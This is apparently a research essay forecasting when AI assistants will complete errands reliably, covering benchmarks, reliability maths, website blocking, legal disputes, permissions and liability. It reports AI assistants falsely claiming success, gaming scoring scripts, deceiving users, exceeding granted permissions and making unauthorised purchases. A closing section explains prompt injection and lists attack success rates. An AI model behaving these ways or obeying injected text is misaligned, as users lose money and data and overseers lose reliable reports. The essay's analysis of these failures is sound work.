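Confidence thresholds like those in Pattie Maes's mail agent could have prevented the mistake about the ride, if the agent's confidence was accurate. They would not have helped with the flight, because the agent never treated the dates as something to decide and so made no prediction for a threshold to check. Agents did better when the problem was visible, asking 2.3 times as many questions as usual when Avery's preferred option was unavailable.

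To try to fix this, Ning and colleagues then had the agent start by reading the request and the log, listing anything it couldn't settle from the log, and asking Avery about it.

| | Sonnet 5, normal | Sonnet 5, clarifying first | Qwen 3.8-27B, normal | Qwen 3.8-27B, clarifying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Required operations carried out | 83.1% | 82.0% | 77.5% | 76.6% |
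| Inferable choices right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Ask-only choices right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

This was enough to put Sonnet 5 ahead of Opus 5, which did not get the extra step. Precision dropped, but the burden on the user was modest. Each task has about 0.9 ask-only details, so Sonnet 5 must have made about one unnecessary request per task, up from one every six or seven tasks. Most people would put up with an extra question before an assistant books a flight, though perhaps not every time it sends a text message.

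Asking the user more questions prevents only some failures. Sonnet 5 still failed 46% of the tasks after clarifying, because it was no better at inferring Avery's preferences or carrying out the operations.

Giving the agent more data about Avery helped it make choices it could infer, but may have made it worse at spotting details it could only learn by asking. Qwen 3.8-27B got about 35% of the inferable choices right without the log and 63% when it saw the 50 most relevant events. Seeing the rest of the log did not improve this further. But its recall on ask-only details fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as it saw more of the log. An agent with plenty of information about its user seems more inclined to guess what it doesn't know.

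### Do newer models handle vague requests better?

The models in Ning and colleagues' test are no longer the newest. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a related problem. They took 74 tasks from existing tests and had an AI model rewrite each instruction in the words of four invented people: an expert in the subject, an older adult, a young adult and somebody with a deadline. The agent had no records to look at, but it could ask up to five questions.

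The average partial score fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the rewritten ones, and every model lost at least 28% of its score. Agents did best with the experts' requests (50.4%) and worst with those of the older adults (40.2%), who are among the people an assistant might help most. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

GPT-6 Astra did not recover the lost points when the researchers required it to ask a question or showed it the user's profile. One reason may be that missing information was often not the cause. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on something the user did mention and got it wrong.

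Another 11.2% were hardly failures. In one task, a user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The automatic check failed it because no offer had gone out, but the simulated user gave it five out of five. Vague requests therefore hurt performance somewhat less than the drop in scores suggests. Most assistants on sale also wait for approval, so they would run into the same problem on a test like this.

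### More access, more to search through

*Claw-Anything* (2026) describes a test with far more data per user. Its designers had an AI model invent people and simulate months of their lives, event by event. The average task comes with about 190,000 words of records and involves ten services, and some tasks require both a computer and a phone. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 34.5% of the 200 tasks on a single attempt. It passed 53.5% at least once in three attempts and 20.0% all three times.

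When the researchers removed the agent's access to the log of the user's activity, its pass rate on tasks that depended on the log fell from 21% to zero. The pass rate on tasks that spanned several services fell from 24% to zero when they removed the tools for those services. So an assistant that can see only the inbox cannot do many of the errands people would want from it.

However, scores also fell as the log grew longer and covered more services. They fell further when the researchers added irrelevant events or contradictory records. For example, the calendar might show everything going to plan while a group chat message reveals a clash. A user who connects every account lets the assistant handle more errands but also gives it more chances to miss something.

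Agents can also do worse when they have too many tools to read all the instructions in advance. An assistant like Dots, which connects to thousands of apps, could not sensibly read them all before each errand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 43.0% of a set of tasks when it started with full instructions for every tool, but only 26.7% when it started with short descriptions and had to look up the instructions for the tools it wanted. Qwen 3.6-27B lost only one point under the same conditions, so developers can probably avoid most of the drop.

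The result that most supports optimistic forecasts came from training. The researchers generated 2,000 practice environments, collected 1,500 successful runs and trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, on those runs. Its pass rate on a single attempt rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, almost matching GPT-5.5. None of the invented people in the practice environments appeared in the test, but the same software generated both, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to that software. Even so, the size of the gain suggests that agents do badly at these jobs partly because they have had little practice, which AI companies can fix much faster than they could fix a basic limit on what models can do.

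### Acting without a request

Several assistants now offer to point things out without being asked, as Claude Duet does with its morning brief. *Claw-Anything* includes tasks in which the agent periodically checks the user's accounts and must make a useful recommendation unprompted. Agents passed 6.7% of these tasks, compared with 25.9% of the tasks that began with a request. The grading may be harsher on the unprompted tasks, since an agent could offer a sensible reminder other than the one the grader expected.

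*π-BENCH* (2026) measures a milder kind of initiative, which is dealing with needs that the user has not mentioned in a request. It follows five invented professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, through 20 working sessions each. The 100 tasks contain 524 hidden requirements, such as a file-naming convention the user settled on weeks earlier. The proactivity score is the share of these requirements that the agent meets without being told, or asks the right question about, before the simulated user has to explain them.

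GPT-5.4 scored 67.0% on proactivity and Kimi K2.5 scored 43.1%. Their partial scores for the finished work were much closer, at 65.6% and 61.6%, because the simulated user supplied whatever the agent missed. A patient user can therefore get nearly the same result from a passive assistant but has to do more of the thinking. The gap between finished work and proactivity was largest when law trainees handed work over to somebody else. In those tasks, agents met 84.1% of the requirements for the finished work but scored only 38.1% on proactivity. They could draft the document but often left the user to point out which papers were missing and who had to do what next.

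When the researchers removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and the score for finished work fell by only 2.5. In this test, remembering earlier sessions mostly saved the user effort and did little to improve the work. But most of the tasks involve professional documents, so the results are weaker evidence about arranging dinners and travel.

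### Would real users get the same results?

The people in these tests are all invented, which makes the tests easier in some ways. The models' training data probably includes a great deal about *The Office*, so they may be able to identify Pam before they open the chat app, but they have no such background on most users' friends. In Avery's log, the reviewers rewrote the evidence wherever a preference looked weak or mixed so that there would be one right answer, whereas real people's preferences are less consistent. The copied websites also lack the login checks and redesigned pages that agents would meet on the live web.

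Other choices make the tests harder than real life. An agent can get some answers only by asking the user, and Ning and colleagues chose ones that differed from the apps' default settings where they could, so that an agent could not succeed by accepting the defaults. A real booking site may suggest a table for two because most people want one, so accepting the default would often work. It is hard to tell whether the tests overstate or understate how well an agent would do with a real person's accounts.

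The AI judges are probably a smaller problem, at least where the researchers have checked them. On 100 of the runs with Avery, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded. Jang and colleagues graded Michael's tasks with a single small model, and their scores for GPT-5.5 have already changed a lot, so small differences on that test mean little.

The age of the models matters more, because only Li and colleagues' results above include a model as new as GPT-6 Astra. Strict completion rose quickly on OSWorld 2.0, so the newest models would probably do better on these tests too. They may improve less at knowing what to ask, since many of the questions models asked in Li and colleagues' test missed the point.

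Measuring how often agents correctly complete errands in people's own accounts would settle many of these doubts, but nobody seems to have published such a study yet. Researchers would need access to many people's private accounts and would have to ask each person whether the result was what they had wanted. The closest studies had other aims. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026) had eight people use an experimental email program as their main inbox for three days, with their real mail, to learn how they would customise it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 people who were new to delegating work to agents each spend about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, to study when they trusted it and when they wanted control.

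## Why does dependable completion arrive later than partial success?

An errand can go wrong at any step, and it succeeds only if every step goes right. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and a mistake at one step makes mistakes at the others no more or less likely, the whole errand succeeds with probability

pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes about 61% of 50-step errands (0.99⁵⁰), while one that gets 99.9% right completes about 95%. Somebody watching the two agents work would have trouble telling them apart, despite this difference in completion rates. Over 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, the first agent would finish about 4% of its jobs and the second about 73%.

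An agent's partial score can be much higher than its completion rate because the score averages across requirements, while completing a task means meeting all of them. If each task has ten requirements and failures are independent, an agent that meets each requirement 90% of the time has a partial score of 90% but completes only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of tasks.

Failures tend to cluster, so the gap between partial and strict completion is usually smaller than it would be if each requirement failed independently. In MyPCBench, which has 6.5 requirements per task, Claude Opus 4.6 had a partial score of 81.8%. Independent failures would imply strict completion of 0.818⁶·⁵, or about 27%, but the model reached 55.4%. An agent that never opens the restaurant site can fail four requirements at once and still meet every requirement of the next task.

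The same multiplication applies to a week of errands. An assistant that gets each errand right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of getting eight in a row right. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to get each errand right about 99.4% of the time.

Researchers measure something similar with pass^k ("pass to the k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. The two figures can differ a lot. If the 90% assistant always succeeds at nine kinds of errand and always fails at a tenth, its pass^8 is 90%, because repeating a task doesn't change the result. But a user who gives it eight errands picked at random has only a 43% chance that all eight succeed.

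### Ord's half-life

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person rather than by the number of steps, because one agent may need 20 clicks for something that another does with a single command. It runs each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results to find the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

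The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, behaves like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

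To find the horizon at some other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

This gives a horizon of 0.32h at 80% reliability, 0.15h at 90% and about h/69 at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon by a factor of roughly ten. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

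Since 69 is about 2⁶·¹, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord used a doubling time of seven months and put the delay at about four years. Horizons have grown faster lately. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). At that rate the delay is about 26 months (21 to 32 across the interval). The January 2026 update from METR gives 165 days for METR's older set of tasks, which would make the delay 33 months.

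The doubling time of METR's time horizon seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Nobody has measured the 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so similar. This is an extrapolation from 80%, and dependable errands need a success rate well above that.

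### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord no longer thinks that AI agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. At a constant rate, the 80% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time) would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured 80% horizons were only about a fifth. Gus Hamilton then fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes with time. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, was around 0.6 for most, and had changed little as models improved.

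A falling failure rate means that agents succeed more often on very long tasks than Ord's first model predicted, but fail more often on short ones, so the 99% horizon is even shorter. The table below compares three curves. Each lag is the time a higher-reliability horizon takes to reach a length that the 50% horizon has already reached, assuming horizons double every 129 days. The middle row uses METR's type of curve with a slope of 0.6, the average slope in the original tests.

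| Curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon | Lag to 95% | Lag to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | h/3.1 | h/14 | h/69 | 16 months | 26 months |
| METR's logistic curve | h/5.0 | h/30 | h/202 | 21 months | 32 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | h/6.6 | h/77 | h/1,160 | 27 months | 43 months |

The logistic and Weibull curves fit the measured results about equally well, but they diverge at the high success rates that assistant tasks require. The gap was wider in Hamilton's own fits than in the table, with the Weibull 99% horizon only a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right. The choice of curve alone gives a forecaster who wants 95% success on the dinner with Ana a range of 16 to 27 months.

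Researchers also dispute why the failure rate falls. Agents that get through the start of a task may have understood it and so be less likely to fail later. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours, and that the failure rate within each task never changes. The average success rate would be 72% for one-hour tasks, 56% for two-hour tasks, 41% at four hours and 29% at eight. The failure rate would then appear to fall from 28% in the first hour to 22% in the second and about 8% an hour after the fourth.

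Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this kind, however precisely measured, cannot show how the failure rate changes within a task, because constant, falling and rising rates can all produce it. If failures do cluster at the start, a user could check only the assistant's first few steps, but if some errands are simply harder than others, the user has to learn which ones.

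Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one, which is an assumption behind pⁿ. In four experiments, two open reasoning models attempted a chain of simple steps, and then a chain twice as long that began with the same steps. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer chain every time. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to look things up in, so the extra material in the prompt lowered accuracy even before the extra steps began. The tasks were artificial and only two models were tested, but an assistant dealing with 20 guests might do worse even at finding the original booking.

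### Horizons for errands

These horizons are too generous for a personal assistant because agents do best at software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for nine existing tests. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. The data were thin. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume how steeply success fell with task length. It also cites a finding by OSWorld's developers that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures, a problem that later models have largely overcome.

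A rough calculation suggests that the gap was still there in mid-2026. The best model in the first round of OSWorld 2.0 fully completed 20.6% of workflows, and the median workflow takes a person about 96 minutes. If we treat every workflow as that long and use METR's slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 20 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on software as about 12 hours. That is 36 times longer, but the estimate's confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the ratio could be as low as 16 or nearly 200.

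Many errands are short, which may be an advantage. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If errands follow the same pattern as software, an assistant that can handle a three-minute errand may not be far from handling a half-hour one.

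The half-hour figure depends on who does the task, though. METR's times are for a skilled person who is new to the job, like a temp. A user who already knows Ana, the restaurants and which guests are touchy about late changes might rearrange the dinner in ten minutes, while a temp with the same inbox could easily need an hour.

Work outside tests is also messier. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of agents, including those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, Naam found the benchmark horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models in September, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours and OpenAI's at about 12 minutes, a 133-fold gap. Naam had to estimate the benchmark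 horizons from other test scores, since METR has not measured many recent models, and the staff's work was AI research, not errands. I would not rely much on the exact ratios, but even a gap a quarter of that size would matter to anyone using METR's chart to forecast when assistants will handle errands.

### Trying the same task again

METR's results for GPT-5 show that an agent can be consistent from one attempt at a task to the next, even when its average success rate is near 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which it was expected to succeed half the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every attempt, six attempts would all have had the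 same result on only about 3% of tasks.

The pattern holds across METR's data. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites an analysis of the horizon for succeeding four times out of four. Under a simple model with a constant failure rate and equally hard tasks, this horizon would be four times shorter than the ordinary one, but it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. At 129 days per doubling, four successes in a row arrive about five months after one success, rather than the eight and a half months expected under the simple model.

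This is encouraging for people who use an assistant for the same few jobs. An assistant that has filed the expenses correctly six times will probably do so again, and its record on that job is a better guide than its average score. But an assistant that has failed to rebook a restaurant will probably fail again if it simply starts over.

### Catching mistakes

The pⁿ formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. People notice and correct many of their mistakes, which may be why their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than the formula predicts. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but noted that a mixture of strong and weak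 participants would produce the same pattern.

To put repair into the formula, let c be the share of its own mistakes that an agent catches and fixes. The chance of success over n steps becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, catching and fixing half its mistakes raises its chance of completing a 50-step task from 61% to 78%. Catching nine in ten raises it to 95%, the same as making a tenth as many mistakes. Developers can therefore make agents more dependable by preventing mistakes or by having agents check their work, and checking may well be easier. As of June, the models XLANG Lab analysed hardly checked their work. They completed almost none of the longest workflows while their partial scores stayed high, as we would expect from agents that work competently but seldom check for mistakes.

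Some mistakes cannot be undone. An assistant can correct a wrong date in its own notes, but if it has already told nine people to come on Tuesday, it cannot take the message back and can only send an apology to each of them.

### When the assistant wrongly reports success

Some evidence suggests that agents often report failures as successes. Agents on Michael Scott's desktop tended to declare a task done too early, and OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it deceived users.

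The clearest measurements come from software. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours if runs that seemed to succeed but involved cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Metavert adds that on METR's tasks of over eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had passed automatic scoring. An agent that games a scoring script misleads whoever relies on the first report, as does an assistant that tells its user a table is booked when it isn't, though the two failures aren't quite the same.

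An assistant that completes more tasks can still be less useful if it falsely reports success. Suppose an errand takes 20 minutes to do by hand and three minutes to check. One assistant completes 90 of 100 errands but reports success on all of them, so the user spends 300 minutes checking and 200 redoing the failures. Another completes only 80 but reports every failure accurately, so its user checks nothing and spends 400 minutes doing the other 20, 100 minutes less than the first user. The first assistant would still rank higher on a test of strict completion.

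### What a mistake costs

How dependable an assistant has to be depends on the errand. If a success saves the user an amount v and a failure costs L, then handing over the errand pays when p × v is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when

p > L / (L + v)

The values below are invented, but they are plausible for somebody whose time is worth $30 an hour.

| Errand | Saved if right | Lost if wrong | Success rate needed |
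|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a reply for the user to edit | $5 | $1 | 17% |
| Booking a table that is free to cancel | $10 | $20 | 67% |
| Paying a bill | $2 | $200 | 99% |

A bad email draft wastes about two minutes of the user's time, so an assistant that is wrong most of the time can still be worth having. A payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover, and paying a bill by hand takes only a few minutes. This difference probably partly explains the autumn's favourable reviews, which were mainly about email. An assistant can be useful for drafts years before anyone should give it access to a bank account, even if its error rate is the same for both.

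Asking the user to confirm each payment lowers the success rate an assistant needs. Suppose the user takes half a minute (worth $0.25) to check a payment and catches nine out of ten wrong ones. Only a tenth of the mistakes then cost $200, and the success rate needed for paying bills falls from 99% to 92%. With a constant failure rate, an agent reaches 92% about three doublings before it reaches 99%, so confirmation brings dependable bill payment forward by roughly 13 months. This still counts as dependable completion because the definition used here allows the user to approve payments.

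The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the user checks each request before approving it. If the user approves out of habit and catches only half of the wrong payments, the required rate goes back up to about 98%. The user also can't catch mistakes that the screen doesn't reveal. A request to approve a $40 deposit shows the restaurant and the amount, but not the message from Ana's brother that the assistant never read.

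Approvals also use up the time the assistant was supposed to save. If each takes $0.25 worth of the user's attention, eight would cancel out the $2 saved by having the assistant pay a bill. For the dinner, the assistant could ask only before cancelling the old table, paying the deposit and writing to the guests. Those three approvals would take up $0.75 worth of attention and cover the steps that are hardest to undo.

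## How much do outside services, permissions and security slow assistants down?

Even an assistant that never made a mistake could fail to move the dinner with Ana, because the restaurant's website might block it. Blocking mostly limits where an assistant works. Permissions and prompt injection affect errands almost everywhere, because they give companies a reason to keep asking users for approval even when the model rarely makes mistakes.

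### Connectors and payments

Each pairing of assistant and service used to need its own connector, so five assistants and 4,000 services would have needed 20,000. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic published in November 2024, cuts this to about 4,005 pieces of work, one for each assistant and each service.

A booking company that supports MCP runs a server that lists functions, such as "find a table" and "change a booking", and the inputs each one needs. The assistant fetches the list, its model picks a function and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the function and returns the result. OpenAI and Google both adopted MCP in 2025.

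Companies still choose which functions to offer, so a hotel might let assistants search for rooms but make customers phone to cancel. The more services an errand involves, the more likely it is that one of them lacks a needed function. If each of three services independently has a 90% chance of supporting what the assistant needs, all three will do so for only about 73% of errands (0.9³).

Payment needs separate arrangements because a shop has to know that the cardholder agreed to the purchase. Two protocols from September 2025 address this. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, the assistant gives the shop a token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed records of what the user authorised. The record lists the exact basket and price if the user is present, or limits the user set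 beforehand if not, such as "a table for four next week, deposit no more than $40".

Both protocols make it easier for a shop to accept an agent's payment, but only if the shop is willing to have agents as customers.

### Why websites block agents

Websites had good reasons to block automated visitors long before assistants could shop online. Ticket touts use bots to buy up seats, thieves use them to try stolen passwords, and competitors use them to copy prices. Security companies such as Cloudflare look for signs of automation, including visits from data centres and unusually regular clicking, and block the visitor or ask it to solve a puzzle. A legitimate assistant that runs in the cloud can show many of the same signs.

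One remedy is for the agent to digitally sign its requests, so that the site can check which company runs the agent. ChatGPT agent has done this since its launch in 2025. But a signature also makes the agent easier to block, so a company that expects a shop to refuse its agent has a reason to leave the signature off.

Some sites restrict assistants in their user agreements. In February 2026, eBay changed its agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents" that don't have its permission. The ban also includes any automated process that tries to place orders without human review, such as the unattended assistants that forecasters have in mind.

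### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

The most important legal dispute so far concerns Perplexity's Comet, whose agent can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. In October 2025, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" and told it to stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, but an appeals court paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

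On 4 August the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw the order out. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which required it to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the judges understood the software:

1. the browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon;
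2. the agent takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers;
3. the servers send back instructions, such as which button to press;
4. the user's browser carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges treated the agent as a tool and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

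The ruling may do little to help the newest assistants. The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that a company runs a greater legal risk if its agent doesn't go through the user's computer, and Dots and Muse both run on cloud machines. The decision was also preliminary, and the judges left open contract claims, including breach of a website's terms of service.

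On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the site's conditions. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rest on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

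Supporters of letting agents in argue that customers are already allowed to shop on Amazon and should be free to choose the software they use to do so. The digital-rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court on the narrower ground that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Perplexity compared its agent to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Judge Milan Smith wrote that banning it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

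Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. California has required delivery apps to get a restaurant's agreement since 2021. But the comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app advertises the restaurant to the public, while an assistant carries out one customer's request.

Amazon also objects on security grounds. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports Amazon's claims that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says Muse can't see the passwords because they go into secure storage. Both could be true, since Amazon may not want Meta to hold its customers' passwords even securely. The appeals court found Amazon's security concerns about Comet unconvincing, but Comet works differently, so that finding doesn't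 settle whether the concerns about Muse are valid.

Advertising gives Amazon another motive. It earned $68 billion from advertisements in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent comparing kettles need not favor the one whose seller paid for the top position. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, Law360 reported. Amazon's position is harder to defend because its Buy for Me feature buys from other companies' websites. Its security concerns could still be sincere, and a shop with no advertising business might reasonably share them.

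Even if Perplexity won its court case completely, Amazon would not have to make its site work for agents. It could still change its pages, add puzzles or ask for a code from the customer's phone at checkout. A court ruling may therefore affect what assistants can do less than an agreement between two companies would.

### What the user has allowed

When a user links an account through a connector, the service usually prompts the user to choose which permissions, or scopes, to grant. Gmail, for example, treats reading mail and sending it as separate scopes. An assistant working through a browser where the user is already logged in has no such limits by default.

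Permissions also allow much more than a single task requires. To tell the guests about the new dinner, an assistant needs permission to send messages, but that permission lets it write to the user's boss too. The assistant has to infer from the request that it should message only the guests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of how well its dots keep to such limits. Each dot did an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, and its permissions often changed without the user saying so. There were no severe breaches, but dots moderately exceeded their permissions, for example by carrying information from one task to another, in 8.6% of the shorter runs and 19.7% of the longer ones. If the risk were the same for every task, we would expect about 14% in the longer runs. The difference could be chance, or assistants may become less reliable at following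 permissions as they do more for a user.

Dots did better when somebody explicitly changed a permission partway through a task, responding correctly in all 17 cases. Explicit instructions such as "only write to people on the original invitation" may therefore be worth giving.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would spend money without authority. It designed the workplace tasks to be confusing, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The rates below are for unauthorised transactions, with and without a written policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation.

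| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Most of GPT-6 Astra's improvement came from better training, and the policy helped it less than it had helped the older model. Ordinary errands should go wrong far less often than these. But the strict dinner criterion set out earlier allows no unapproved spending in 300 requests, so even an assistant that spent without approval on only 0.5% of requests would fail it more than three times out of four.

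Users also have to trust that their settings work. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported that Perplexity faced a class action in November 2026 over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history worked. The court has not yet decided the claim.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

The law protects people fairly well against card thieves, but less well against assistants that misunderstand instructions. In the US, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. A user who gave an assistant the card and asked it to buy shoes would have trouble arguing that a pair in the wrong size was unauthorised. Debit-card rules generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the account holder gave the card to the person who made it, at least until the holder tells the bank to stop that person's payments. Lawmakers wrote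 these rules with relatives and employees in mind, and it is unclear how the rules apply if planted text tricks an assistant into paying a stranger.

The reasoning in the Perplexity ruling helps people use agents in shops, but it might also make it harder for them to get their money back. If an agent is only a tool and the user is the one accessing the shop, a bank might argue that the user also made the purchase. This is speculation, because the judges decided nothing about payments.

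Two recent laws make it somewhat easier to hold companies responsible. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a California court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the customer still has to prove the rest of the case. In the EU, member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product-liability rules that treat software as a product. Those rules cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a purely financial loss, such as $300 wasted by an assistant.

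EU shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, so they could undo many of an assistant's mistakes. But the right doesn't cover hotel, hire car or restaurant bookings for a particular date, which are typical tasks for an assistant.

Companies could remove much of the uncertainty by promising refunds. If one purchase in a hundred went wrong and cost $20 to fix, a guarantee would cost 20 cents per purchase. If each mistake cost $200, roughly the average Muse purchase, the guarantee would cost $2 per purchase, which is a lot for a free product. Companies would also have to deal with customers who changed their minds and blamed the assistant. Signed records of what the user authorised would help to settle such cases, but only if the original request was clear.

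### Prompt injection

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as text in the same input. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the email as information, but models sometimes follow instructions in the email anyway. An attacker can use this to try to make the assistant act against its user.

The damage an attacker can do through an assistant depends on what else the assistant can do. Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. A personal assistant usually has all three, and if it can also make payments, an attacker could exploit that too. Malicious text on a web page might cause a chatbot that only summarises pages to mislead its reader, but it could cause an assistant to forward the user's bank statements.

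Models have become much harder to attack over the past year. The results below come from the laboratories' own reports and press accounts of them. All of them count an attack as successful if it gets the model to do what the attacker wants.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Web browser, with safeguards | 100 per scenario | 1.4% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
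| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

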